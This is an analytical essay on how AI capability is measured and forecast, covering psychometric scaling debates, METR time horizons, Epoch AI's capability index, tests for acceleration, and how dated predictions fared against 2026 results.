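Each unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs for a task by 2.7, and each unit of ability divides it by 2.7. Most adults can answer a times-table question in a second. They might need weeks with textbooks to complete an entrance exam in postgraduate mathematics, while a doctoral student needs an hour. Few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If AI models move up the difficulty scale at a steady pace, the time people need for the tasks those models can do will grow exponentially, because human time rises exponentially with difficulty.

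The straight line that *BRIDGE* found between difficulty and the logarithm of human time fits this account. However, *BRIDGE* calculates difficulty with the logistic formula, so the even spacing of its difficulty scale is partly a convention. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, so hours are meaningful in their own right. The length of the tasks models can do has grown exponentially, but it is a further interpretation to say that capability has too.

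### What psychologists made of the problem

Psychologists have debated for much longer than AI researchers whether equal intervals on a scale represent equal differences in ability. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argued that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities, as lengths are, without testing that assumption. Abilities might have only an order, in which case we could rank people by ability but not say how far apart they are. Theories of child development can explain why one puzzle is harder than another, but no theory explains what would make a puzzle require exactly twice the ability.

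Defenders of item response theory answered that researchers test the assumption that ability is a quantity whenever they check how well the formula fits. Michell disagreed, because test makers usually throw out the questions that fit badly. A good fit then shows that they can build a test to match the formula, which doesn't establish that ability is a quantity.

He also pointed out that perfect testing conditions would, paradoxically, destroy the scale's intervals, whereas better conditions make a thermometer more precise. If testers could remove all luck and distraction, people would always solve questions below their ability and always fail those above it. The results would rank people and questions perfectly, but the S-curve would become a vertical step, with no slope from which to calculate distances.

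On METR's tasks, an AI model usually either always solves a given task or always fails it. The gentle slope of the curve relating a model's success rate to task length must therefore come largely from differences between tasks, including the designers' choice of tasks. METR can still use human time as its unit, but an index such as the ECI has no such unit, so the distances between its scores depend partly on how test designers mixed easy and hard questions.

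Michell described a way to look for real intervals, based on the theory of conjoint measurement. It compares a strong test-taker on a hard test with a weaker one on an easier test. The invented scores below pass one such check.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 95% | 50% |
| B | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| C | 27% | 50% | 5% |

A's score on Test 1 equals B's on Test 2, so the capability gap between A and B must match the difficulty gap between Tests 1 and 2. B's score on Test 3 equals C's on Test 1, so the gap between B and C must match the gap between Tests 3 and 1. Adding these gaps, the gap between A and C must match the gap between Tests 3 and 2. A must therefore score the same on Test 3 as C does on Test 2, and both score 50%. If A had scored 60% on Test 3, no set of capabilities and difficulties could fit the table, whichever S-curve the tester used.

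This check tests the intervals without assuming a link function, but it requires benchmarks with the same slope, and the ECI's have very different slopes. Passing it wouldn't settle the choice between a straight line and an exponential, since C and K predict the same scores. Michell himself considers such checks second best to a theory of what makes tasks difficult.

Followers of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch think his model already gives them a true interval scale. The model is the logistic formula with the same slope for every question. Truong and Koyejo (2025) explain in *AI Measurement Science* that this makes the comparison between two test-takers the same on every question. If A's odds of success are four times B's on one question, they are four times B's on all of them. A then succeeds 80% of the time where B succeeds 50%, and 31% where B succeeds 10%. Under this model, the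 total score also contains all the information the answers give about ability.

The ECI lacks this property because its slopes vary across benchmarks. A ten-point lead multiplies a model's odds by 8.2 on ARC-AGI but only by 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a much gentler slope.

*Scientific Measurement*, from the Rasch school, replies to Michell that the Rasch model sets a strict requirement against which the data can be tested. This is a fair defence of the method, but it would help AI forecasters only if enough benchmarks passed. Dropping every benchmark with an unusual slope would leave a narrower index. Its units would still describe the odds of answering test questions correctly, which might not rise in proportion to anything a user cares about.

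Robert Mokken's 1971 approach requires only that the chance of success rises with ability and that the curves showing this for different questions don't cross. It can rank people and questions, but nothing more. Even these requirements are too strict for some AI benchmarks. ARC-AGI should be harder than WeirdML for a model at ECI 140 but easier for a model at 150. Their curves cross, so the two tests have no fixed order of difficulty.

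### Growth curves that change with the ruler

Tracking a schoolchild's progress over several years poses almost the same problem as constructing the ECI. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so test makers give neighbouring year groups some of the same questions and use these shared questions to put the tests on one scale, a method called vertical scaling.

The Rasch model works well when its assumptions hold. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated pupils whose average ability rose by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units in successive years, and the model recovered gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. In a similar simulation, an older method by Louis Thurstone estimated a gain of 0.8 as 0.34. Using a different unit is harmless in itself, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius, but a method that stretches one part of the scale more than another distorts comparisons between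 gains.

*Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. American schools often report a grade equivalent, the school year in which a pupil's performance is typical. By definition, the typical child gains one unit every year. On a scale from item response theory, the same children gain less each year as they get older. In the paper's hypothetical example, the spread of scores within a grade stays constant on the item response scale but triples between the first and twelfth grades when measured in grade equivalents.

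A comparison with height shows how age equivalents can distort growth. In data on 160 boys, average height rose by 7.4 cm between the ages of 13 and 14 but by only 1 cm between 17 and 18. In age equivalents, both are one year of growth. Between 14 and 18, the spread in height fell from 7.9 cm to 6.5 cm, but it more than doubled in age equivalents.

AI researchers use similar units when they describe a gain as "six months of progress" or as half the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These units are fine for explaining the size of a gain. But if you measure each year's progress in years of typical progress, the trend will always look steady, so the unit can't show whether progress is speeding up.

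On real tests, the direction of a growth trend has been more consistent across scales than its size. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, found that growth slowed on every version of the scale they built, although some versions were stretched and others compressed. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared the scales of 16 American states. Average yearly growth in reading fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8, and growth slowed in 15 of the states. But the gain between grades 3 and 4 ranged from 0.33 to 1.29 across states, and the known features of the scales explained little of the difference. Some of it may reflect real differences between schools.

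AI forecasters could copy Briggs and Weeks's approach and refit an index with several link functions and sets of benchmarks. An acceleration that appears in every version deserves more trust than one that appears only with the logistic curve. Refitting wouldn't catch a fault that all the versions share, such as a change in the kind of benchmark being written.

### Whether a forecaster needs equal intervals

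Epoch AI says the ECI has equal steps, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The claim is hard to check because only the formula defines impressiveness. Researchers could define it independently by asking experts which of two upgrades was bigger, much as Stevens built a loudness scale by asking listeners to judge the ratios between pairs of tones. Until someone does this, ten ECI points mean a fixed change in the odds of success on a given benchmark, which is a useful but narrower claim.

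A more practical reply is that forecasters don't need equal intervals, only a trend that has been stable and a threshold that matters. Stevens himself saw little point in banning averages of ordinal data, since they often lead to fruitful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to letting his categories guide the design of statistical software. Whether a model has passed a threshold depends only on order, so the date it passes should be the same on any scale that preserves the order.

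The predicted date of passing the threshold depends on the scale, even though the actual date doesn't. Suppose the best horizon rises from 2 to 8 hours in one year, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks. Each row of the table extends this trend in a straight line, using a different version of the same measure.

| Straight line through | Change in the past year | Time from 8 to 128 hours |
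|---|---|---|
| 1 / hours | 0.5 to 0.125 | about 4 months |
| Logarithm of hours | 2 doublings | 2 years |
| Square root of hours | 1.41 to 2.83 | 6 years |
| Hours | 2 to 8 | 20 years |

All four versions rank the models in the same order and match exactly for the past year, but their dates differ by a factor of more than sixty. So even a forecaster who only wants a date has to choose a scale, which means deciding which quantity will keep growing by the same amount each year.

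Past data can rule out some of the choices. Horizons rose by about 50 minutes in the six years to early 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line would have put them at roughly one hour in November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours. METR also found that an exponential fitted the earlier data better than a hyperbola, the curve in the first row. Forecasters therefore have a good practical reason to prefer doublings, whatever the true units of capability are.

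Even on a logarithmic scale, time horizons haven't followed one straight line, because the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6. Going from 8 to 128 hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months at the older rate and a little over 14 at the newer one. Even a long record is also weaker evidence about task lengths that no model has reached. If tasks of several weeks turn out to be unusually hard for their length, horizons could stop following a straight line at the lengths being forecast, however well the scale worked before.

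## What the scales have predicted, and how the predictions fared

Several forecasters have used these scales to make predictions with specific dates, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The best-known is from March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues at METR extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time and expected models to reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

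### Forecasts of time horizons

The same trend predicts a horizon of about six hours for November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Models were a little over two doublings ahead of the forecast, or about 15 months at the forecast pace. A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach it around September 2027 if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and around June 2028 if the doubling time immediately returns to seven months. Both dates are earlier than the range in the paper.

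Kwa and colleagues had also noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every four months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, that rate gives 26.7 hours after 20 months. The near-perfect match is partly luck, and Kwa and colleagues had good reason not to lead with a trend that rested on about half a dozen models. The difficulty for forecasters here was choosing between two trends on the scale, not the scale itself. The shorter, noisier trend predicted better.

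By late 2025, METR's own staff were giving the recent pace more weight. In a rough poll, they gave the best 50% horizon an average 68% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance of passing 32 hours. At the time, the latest model METR had measured had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to only about 10 hours by the end of 2026. Interpolating between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale puts the staff's median near 22 hours and the November result of 27 hours at about their 61st percentile. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and respondents also saw a substantial chance that METR wouldn't be able to report a comparable figure.

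Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called this much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also produced a C compiler and a web browser, which would take people weeks or months. She guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

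| Forecast | Made | Best 50% horizon | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | March 2025 | about 6 hours | November 2026 |
| Four-month doubling | March 2025 | about 27 hours | November 2026 |
| METR staff, interpolated median | late 2025 | about 22 hours | end of 2026 |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours | end of 2026 |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | over 100 hours | end of 2026 |
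| Measured on METR's new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

Taken at face value, the measurement fits Cotra's first forecast better than her second. Going from 27 to 100 hours takes 1.9 doublings, or about seven months even at the fast pace.

### When the tasks change before the result comes in

The table compares forecasts about one set of tasks with measurements on another. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and had added harder tasks by November. Costa examined the January change using seven models with horizons on both the old and new suites. Each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A seven-month doubling time on the old suite would therefore appear as 5.8 months on the new one.

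Converting the March 2025 forecast in this way raises it from about 6 hours to 9, or to 13 at the top of the confidence interval. So the new tasks could explain part of the forecast's error, but probably less than half.

The November change may have worked in the opposite direction. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, which looks like a return to the old pace. Yet Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures could be right if the newer tasks give the same model a shorter horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model released in February would have had a horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours on the November scale, depending on whether the 27-hour model came out in November or September.

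In that case, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to roughly 45 to 70 hours on the old ones. Cotra's January median would then be too low by a factor of two or three, and the event to which METR staff gave a 29% chance would have happened. Alternatively, the February figure, which has a very wide confidence interval, may have been too high. Forecasters could tell which explanation is right by checking the horizons of early-2026 models on the new tasks. Until they do, they shouldn't treat the January forecast as a near-perfect hit.

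### Forecasts from the capability index

Before using their index to forecast, Ho and colleagues tested it on past data. They fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models released before September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated progress. They had deliberately picked the worst possible starting date, just before the first reasoning models were released, and every later record holder in their data was a reasoning model.

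Newer data make the miss look larger. Epoch AI has since fitted a line to the best non-reasoning models up to February 2025. Extending it to August 2025 gives an ECI of 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month, a gap of about ten months of progress at the faster pace that followed. Even with a good scale, forecasters can't predict a new training method by extending a straight line.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They extrapolated this to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with GPT-5's 2.65. The ECI's two anchor models are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The forecast is therefore for a gain of roughly 13 ECI points a year, reaching about 192 in October 2028.

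That path reaches 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about half a year ahead of the path. If the frontier gains 14 points a year from there, it will reach 192 in early 2028. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has changed the data and the fitting method since the paper.

Ho and colleagues also converted the 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That number is hard to interpret, because putting 4.4 into their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 forty-hour weeks or 11 weeks around the clock, and neither matches 17. The conversion also extends far beyond any measured horizon, so the index score is the better thing to check in 2028.

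A shorter forecast shows how much the frontier moves around its trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to reasoning models using data up to 1 September 2026, and published a range with a 90% chance of containing the next record:

| Date | Trend | 90% range | Record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 162.5 |
| 12 November 2026 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 | 174 |

The record scores in early September and ten weeks later were both compatible with steady growth of 14 points a year. In early September, the record had stood since 9 June and was close to falling below the range, so a forecaster could easily have concluded that progress was slowing. Ten weeks later, the record was at the top of the range, and the same forecaster might have concluded that progress was speeding up.

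### Searching for a break in the trend

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues take the capability scores of successive record holders and fit two straight lines that meet at a point. They estimate the date of that point along with the two slopes. If the second slope is at least a set multiple of the first, such as twice as steep, they count it as an acceleration.

To test this, they simulated model capabilities that rose steadily and then sped up on a chosen date, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy benchmark scores from the simulation, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and looked for the acceleration. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four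 times as long. A larger acceleration was barely easier to detect than a doubling.

They then simulated worlds with no acceleration. The procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the procedure catches every real acceleration, a detection should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that progress has sped up from 10% to only 23%, or from 50% to 72%.

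Epoch AI's data suggest why quick detection is so unreliable. They contain 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, typically about two every three months, and the models' scores scatter around the trend by roughly 1.1 points. With three records spread over three months, the error in the estimated slope is about 6 points a year, which is large compared with a trend of 14 points a year. After a year, the error falls to a little over 1 point a year. Testing many possible break dates also makes a steep second line more likely to appear by chance.

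On real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This narrowly missed the threshold of 2, so the procedure would not have raised an alarm. But the threshold is only a convention, and 1.95 is practically the same as 2. Ho and colleagues note that progress in METR's data also sped up in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75 if the doubling time fell from seven months to four.

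Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures more strictly: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It repeated this with several ways of choosing which AI models to include, one of which stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

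Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves fit almost as well, so the data don't establish an exact growth rate.

A single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for such conditions. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in trend could easily have gone unnoticed. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. They can't show whether writing or scientific judgement also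 improved faster.

### Whether the 2024 acceleration was real

The August 2026 critic of the ECI and METR's chart suggests instead that changes in the tests could look like changes in the models. Tests that demand more reasoning and have steeper slopes entered the ECI around 2024. METR's suite joins very short tasks to longer ones, and the measurement could change where they meet.

This could happen to the index even if the arithmetic were correct. A steep test has more influence on a capability estimate than a shallow one. With the same score and noise, a test with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 counts about seven times as much as one with WeirdML's slope of 0.08. Suppose models had always gained 8 points a year in general knowledge and 16 in reasoning. If knowledge tests dominated the index until April 2024 and reasoning tests dominated it afterwards, measured progress would double on that date,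 although neither skill had started improving faster.

The seam in METR's scale has a different cause. METR timed its own staff on the shortest tasks and outside professionals on most of the longer ones, using different software for each group. If one group's times were too long relative to the other's, horizons would jump as models moved from the shortest tasks to the longer ones.

The timing counts against this second explanation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, already had a horizon of several minutes, so the best models had passed the seam about a year before the break. METR's horizons also closely match Nguyen and Fithian's capability estimates, which would be surprising if the seam had badly distorted the chart. But both analyses use the same tasks, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be otherwise.

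The objection to the index is harder to dismiss. Of Epoch AI's four measures, the WeirdML index is the only one based on a single benchmark and the only one that shows no break. The mathematics index combines old and new tests, so a change in the mix of tests could affect it too.

MATH, a fixed benchmark that requires reasoning, gives ambiguous evidence of acceleration because the result depends on the start date. Its best score rose by about 0.8 log-odds units in the year to June 2023 and by about 1.3 a year from then until the start of 2025, which looks like an acceleration. If the earlier period starts in August 2021 instead, to include the jump from Google's Minerva, its rate is about 1.9 a year and there is no acceleration.

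Reasoning models don't fully explain the April 2024 break either, because the first one came out five months later. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, barely above GPT-4's 126.2 in March 2023. By October 2024 the best non-reasoning model had reached 134.3. Some of the break may therefore be ordinary catching up after an unusually flat year. The margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are about nine and seven points wide, so even the flat year is uncertain.

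Comparing models from the same period avoids the problem of changing tests. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and GPT-4.5, a much larger non-reasoning model, two months later. o1 scored 142.7 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, with 90% ranges that don't overlap. The jump that came with reasoning was therefore probably real, at least for the skills these benchmarks cover. It is less certain that the trend afterwards was twice as steep.

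Researchers could test which of the two explanations is right by running models from 2022 and 2023 on reasoning tests written later. Many open-weight models from those years are still available. If their reasoning scores were already rising at the later pace, the break came from the mixture of tests. If the scores rose slowly until 2024, the models began improving faster. The tests would need to be moderately difficult, because the old models would score near zero on the hardest ones.

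Epoch AI could also refit the index with a fixed set of tests, or leave out groups of tests one at a time. A real acceleration should still appear at about the same date, while an artefact should shrink or move when the tests that caused it are removed. METR could run an equivalent check on its chart by having the same people do tasks from both sides of the seam in the same working environment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

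METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a more recent acceleration. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's private version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be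 surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, the Anthropic figure exaggerates the change.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table shows progress from Claude 3 Opus, which led the field in February 2024, to the best models of autumn 2025, and from those models to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

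| | Score in autumn 2025 | ECI points a year before | ECI points a year since | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Anthropic model | 146.9 | 12.9 | about 24 | 1.9 |
| Best model from any developer | 150.3 | 14.8 | about 22 | 1.5 |

Both ratios are close to METR's, and the gap between the two may have another cause. Anthropic started the first period in the lead, finished it 3.4 points behind, and had regained the lead by the end of the second. Some of its acceleration therefore came from catching up, which can't continue once a company is in front. The lower ratio is the better guide for forecasting the frontier, but even that depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2, which was well above the trend. If the second period ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ratios are 1.7 and 1.2.

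A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one larger model adds an extra 6, it gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's public graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fitted quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later gave a figure of 1.69. METR had argued against a jump alone, but these fits combine a jump with a smaller acceleration.

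Anthropic's figures make a jump plausible. The company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 AECI points above the trend through its earlier models, but the smaller Claude Opus 4.7, released later, only about 1 point above. Distinguishing a jump from a faster trend requires scores from more new models. Those scores should run parallel to the old trend line if there was a jump, and rise further and further above it if there was a lasting acceleration.

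Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The capability scores alone could not support that figure, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

Forecasters nevertheless changed their predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

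Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's estimate to infer how much AI is speeding up researchers. Progress comes from computing power and better software, so if computing power grows at the same rate as before, software progress must speed up by more than overall progress. Better software requires experiments and labour. In Cotra's simple model, the speed-up of labour is the square of the speed-up of software progress. The table applies this reasoning to METR's range of estimates, assuming that software originally supplied half of all progress.

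| Overall progress | Software progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times as fast | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra estimated the labour speed-up at about ten times, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. She noted that Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times, which gives her estimate some support. But the calculation turns a moderate disagreement about the slope of an index into a huge disagreement about how much AI helps researchers, and any forecast built on it has the same weakness.

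### How much independent evidence there is

Forecasts that agree are more convincing if they rest on different data. Costa checked this in August 2026 by auditing the public evidence used in AI forecasting. The audit covers 62 models, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections. Costa originally wanted to forecast capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model.

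Relating compute to METR horizons turned out to be almost impossible because only seven of the 62 models had estimates of both. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon. A line fitted to the seven models would describe only a few older systems whose developers happened to leave enough information to estimate compute.

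The evidence was also concentrated, with METR's time-horizon programme supplying 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative findings. Costa calculated the effective number of sources as 1 divided by the sum of each source's squared share of the findings. The result was 1.85, about what it would be if all the findings had come from two equally large sources.

Costa chose the models partly for this attempted analysis, so the share from METR doesn't describe AI evaluation in general. An audit built around Epoch AI's thousands of benchmark scores would look quite different. But forecasts of time horizons do depend heavily on METR's measurements, which are the starting point for the March 2025 extrapolation, the staff poll and both of Cotra's predictions. If METR's long tasks are unusual, all four forecasts share the resulting error, and later results from the same programme may not reveal it.

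Better links between old and new tests would help. The audit had seven models tested on both METR's original suite and its January 2026 suite. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the suites in the size of a doubling would take about 31, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

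## What a high score says about real work

Better links between METR's suites would show how much models have improved at the kind of task METR sets. But most readers of a capability forecast want to know whether AI could, for example, run a research project or replace a team of programmers. Whether METR's scores are evidence of that is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure.

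A test can give precise, repeatable results that follow a smooth trend and still have poor construct validity. Suppose horizons double every four months on tests and every eight months in real work. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart. After two years, test horizons have doubled six times and real-work horizons three times, so the ratio between them has grown eightfold. The test results would look the same if the ratio had stayed constant, so forecasters can detect the change only by measuring real work as well.

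### How measurement selects the tasks

METR runs about a thousand attempts to measure one model's time horizon, so a computer has to do most of the scoring. This excludes work whose quality depends on taste or on what happens months later. METR also needs to know how long each task takes people, and the instructions have to be complete so that people and the model start with the same information.

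Software and mathematics problems meet these conditions more easily than most work. They also suit reinforcement learning, so the skills that are easiest to test are often the ones developers can improve fastest. Scores can therefore rise faster than general ability even if no developer trains on the test itself.

Kwa and colleagues, quoted in Transformer, named several other differences between METR's tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents. They rarely limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it. A working programmer edits code that colleagues are changing at the same time, and one bad command can take a service offline.

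### Other fields and messier tasks

METR applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks in other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for software tasks and on-screen computer use differ by a factor of 40 to 100. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

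The study is good evidence that the trend isn't limited to software. But most of its benchmarks also have clear instructions and fixed answers, so it is much weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade.

Kwa and colleagues rated every task that takes people a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors", such as whether the environment changes or a single mistake is costly. They then compared how models did on the messier and tidier halves. No model they tested solved more than 30% of the messier half. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work.

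The 30% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If the messier tasks were also longer, models would do worse on them regardless of messiness. The models also all date from March 2025 or earlier. For forecasting, the trend matters more, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of slower progress or a plateau on the messier half of the tasks. That supports a constant gap, but only over a limited range. None of their tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

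Scores also depend on how the work is marked. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. It has also reported that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software, would not be accepted into the projects they were written for. Tests can show that a change works, but the project's maintainers also have to read it and build on it later.

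### Trials with working developers

In a trial, people can bring their own work, so testers don't have to invent realistic tasks. For METR's first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

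The slowdown in the trial seems to conflict with METR's chart, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes at the time. Much of the conflict disappears when task lengths are compared for people who know the code equally well. The trial's tasks took an average of about two hours for developers who knew the code. On another set of tasks, the maintainers of a code base were 5 to 18 times faster than the newcomers METR timed. At that ratio, two hours of a maintainer's work would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. With a 50-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, a model would complete only 4 to 10% of such tasks. This is a loose prediction because developers can also use AI for small parts of a task, but it makes a slowdown much less surprising.

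More recent models do speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR no longer trusts the trial's design to measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time on 50 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If developers withhold half of the tasks AI helps with, the measured saving will be only 17%. Developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer had a clear meaning.

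### Tasks that need judgement

Models did badly at some open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update. They struggled to design useful evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing evaluations, though, with METR rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models above that bar apparently still don't produce evaluations that METR would use.

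In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from the InnovationEval test.

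METR has since added such tasks to its routine checks. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026).

Forecasters can't yet do much with the results. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but it has no unit, so we can't compare its size to a tenfold rise in time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

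### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also see how agents do on the work their own staff give them. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

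The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has newer figures. The first two rows of the table show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from drawing METR's logistic curve through those shares, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

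| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve is right. The 80% horizons are rough guesses because they also lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. The 50% horizons are more reliable. The October 50% horizon is about the same as the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 14 months earlier, using its own tasks.

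Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models. Assuming equally long tasks and a slope of 0.6, that gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in time horizon. A single time horizon for "AI research" therefore hides a lot of variation, even within one company.

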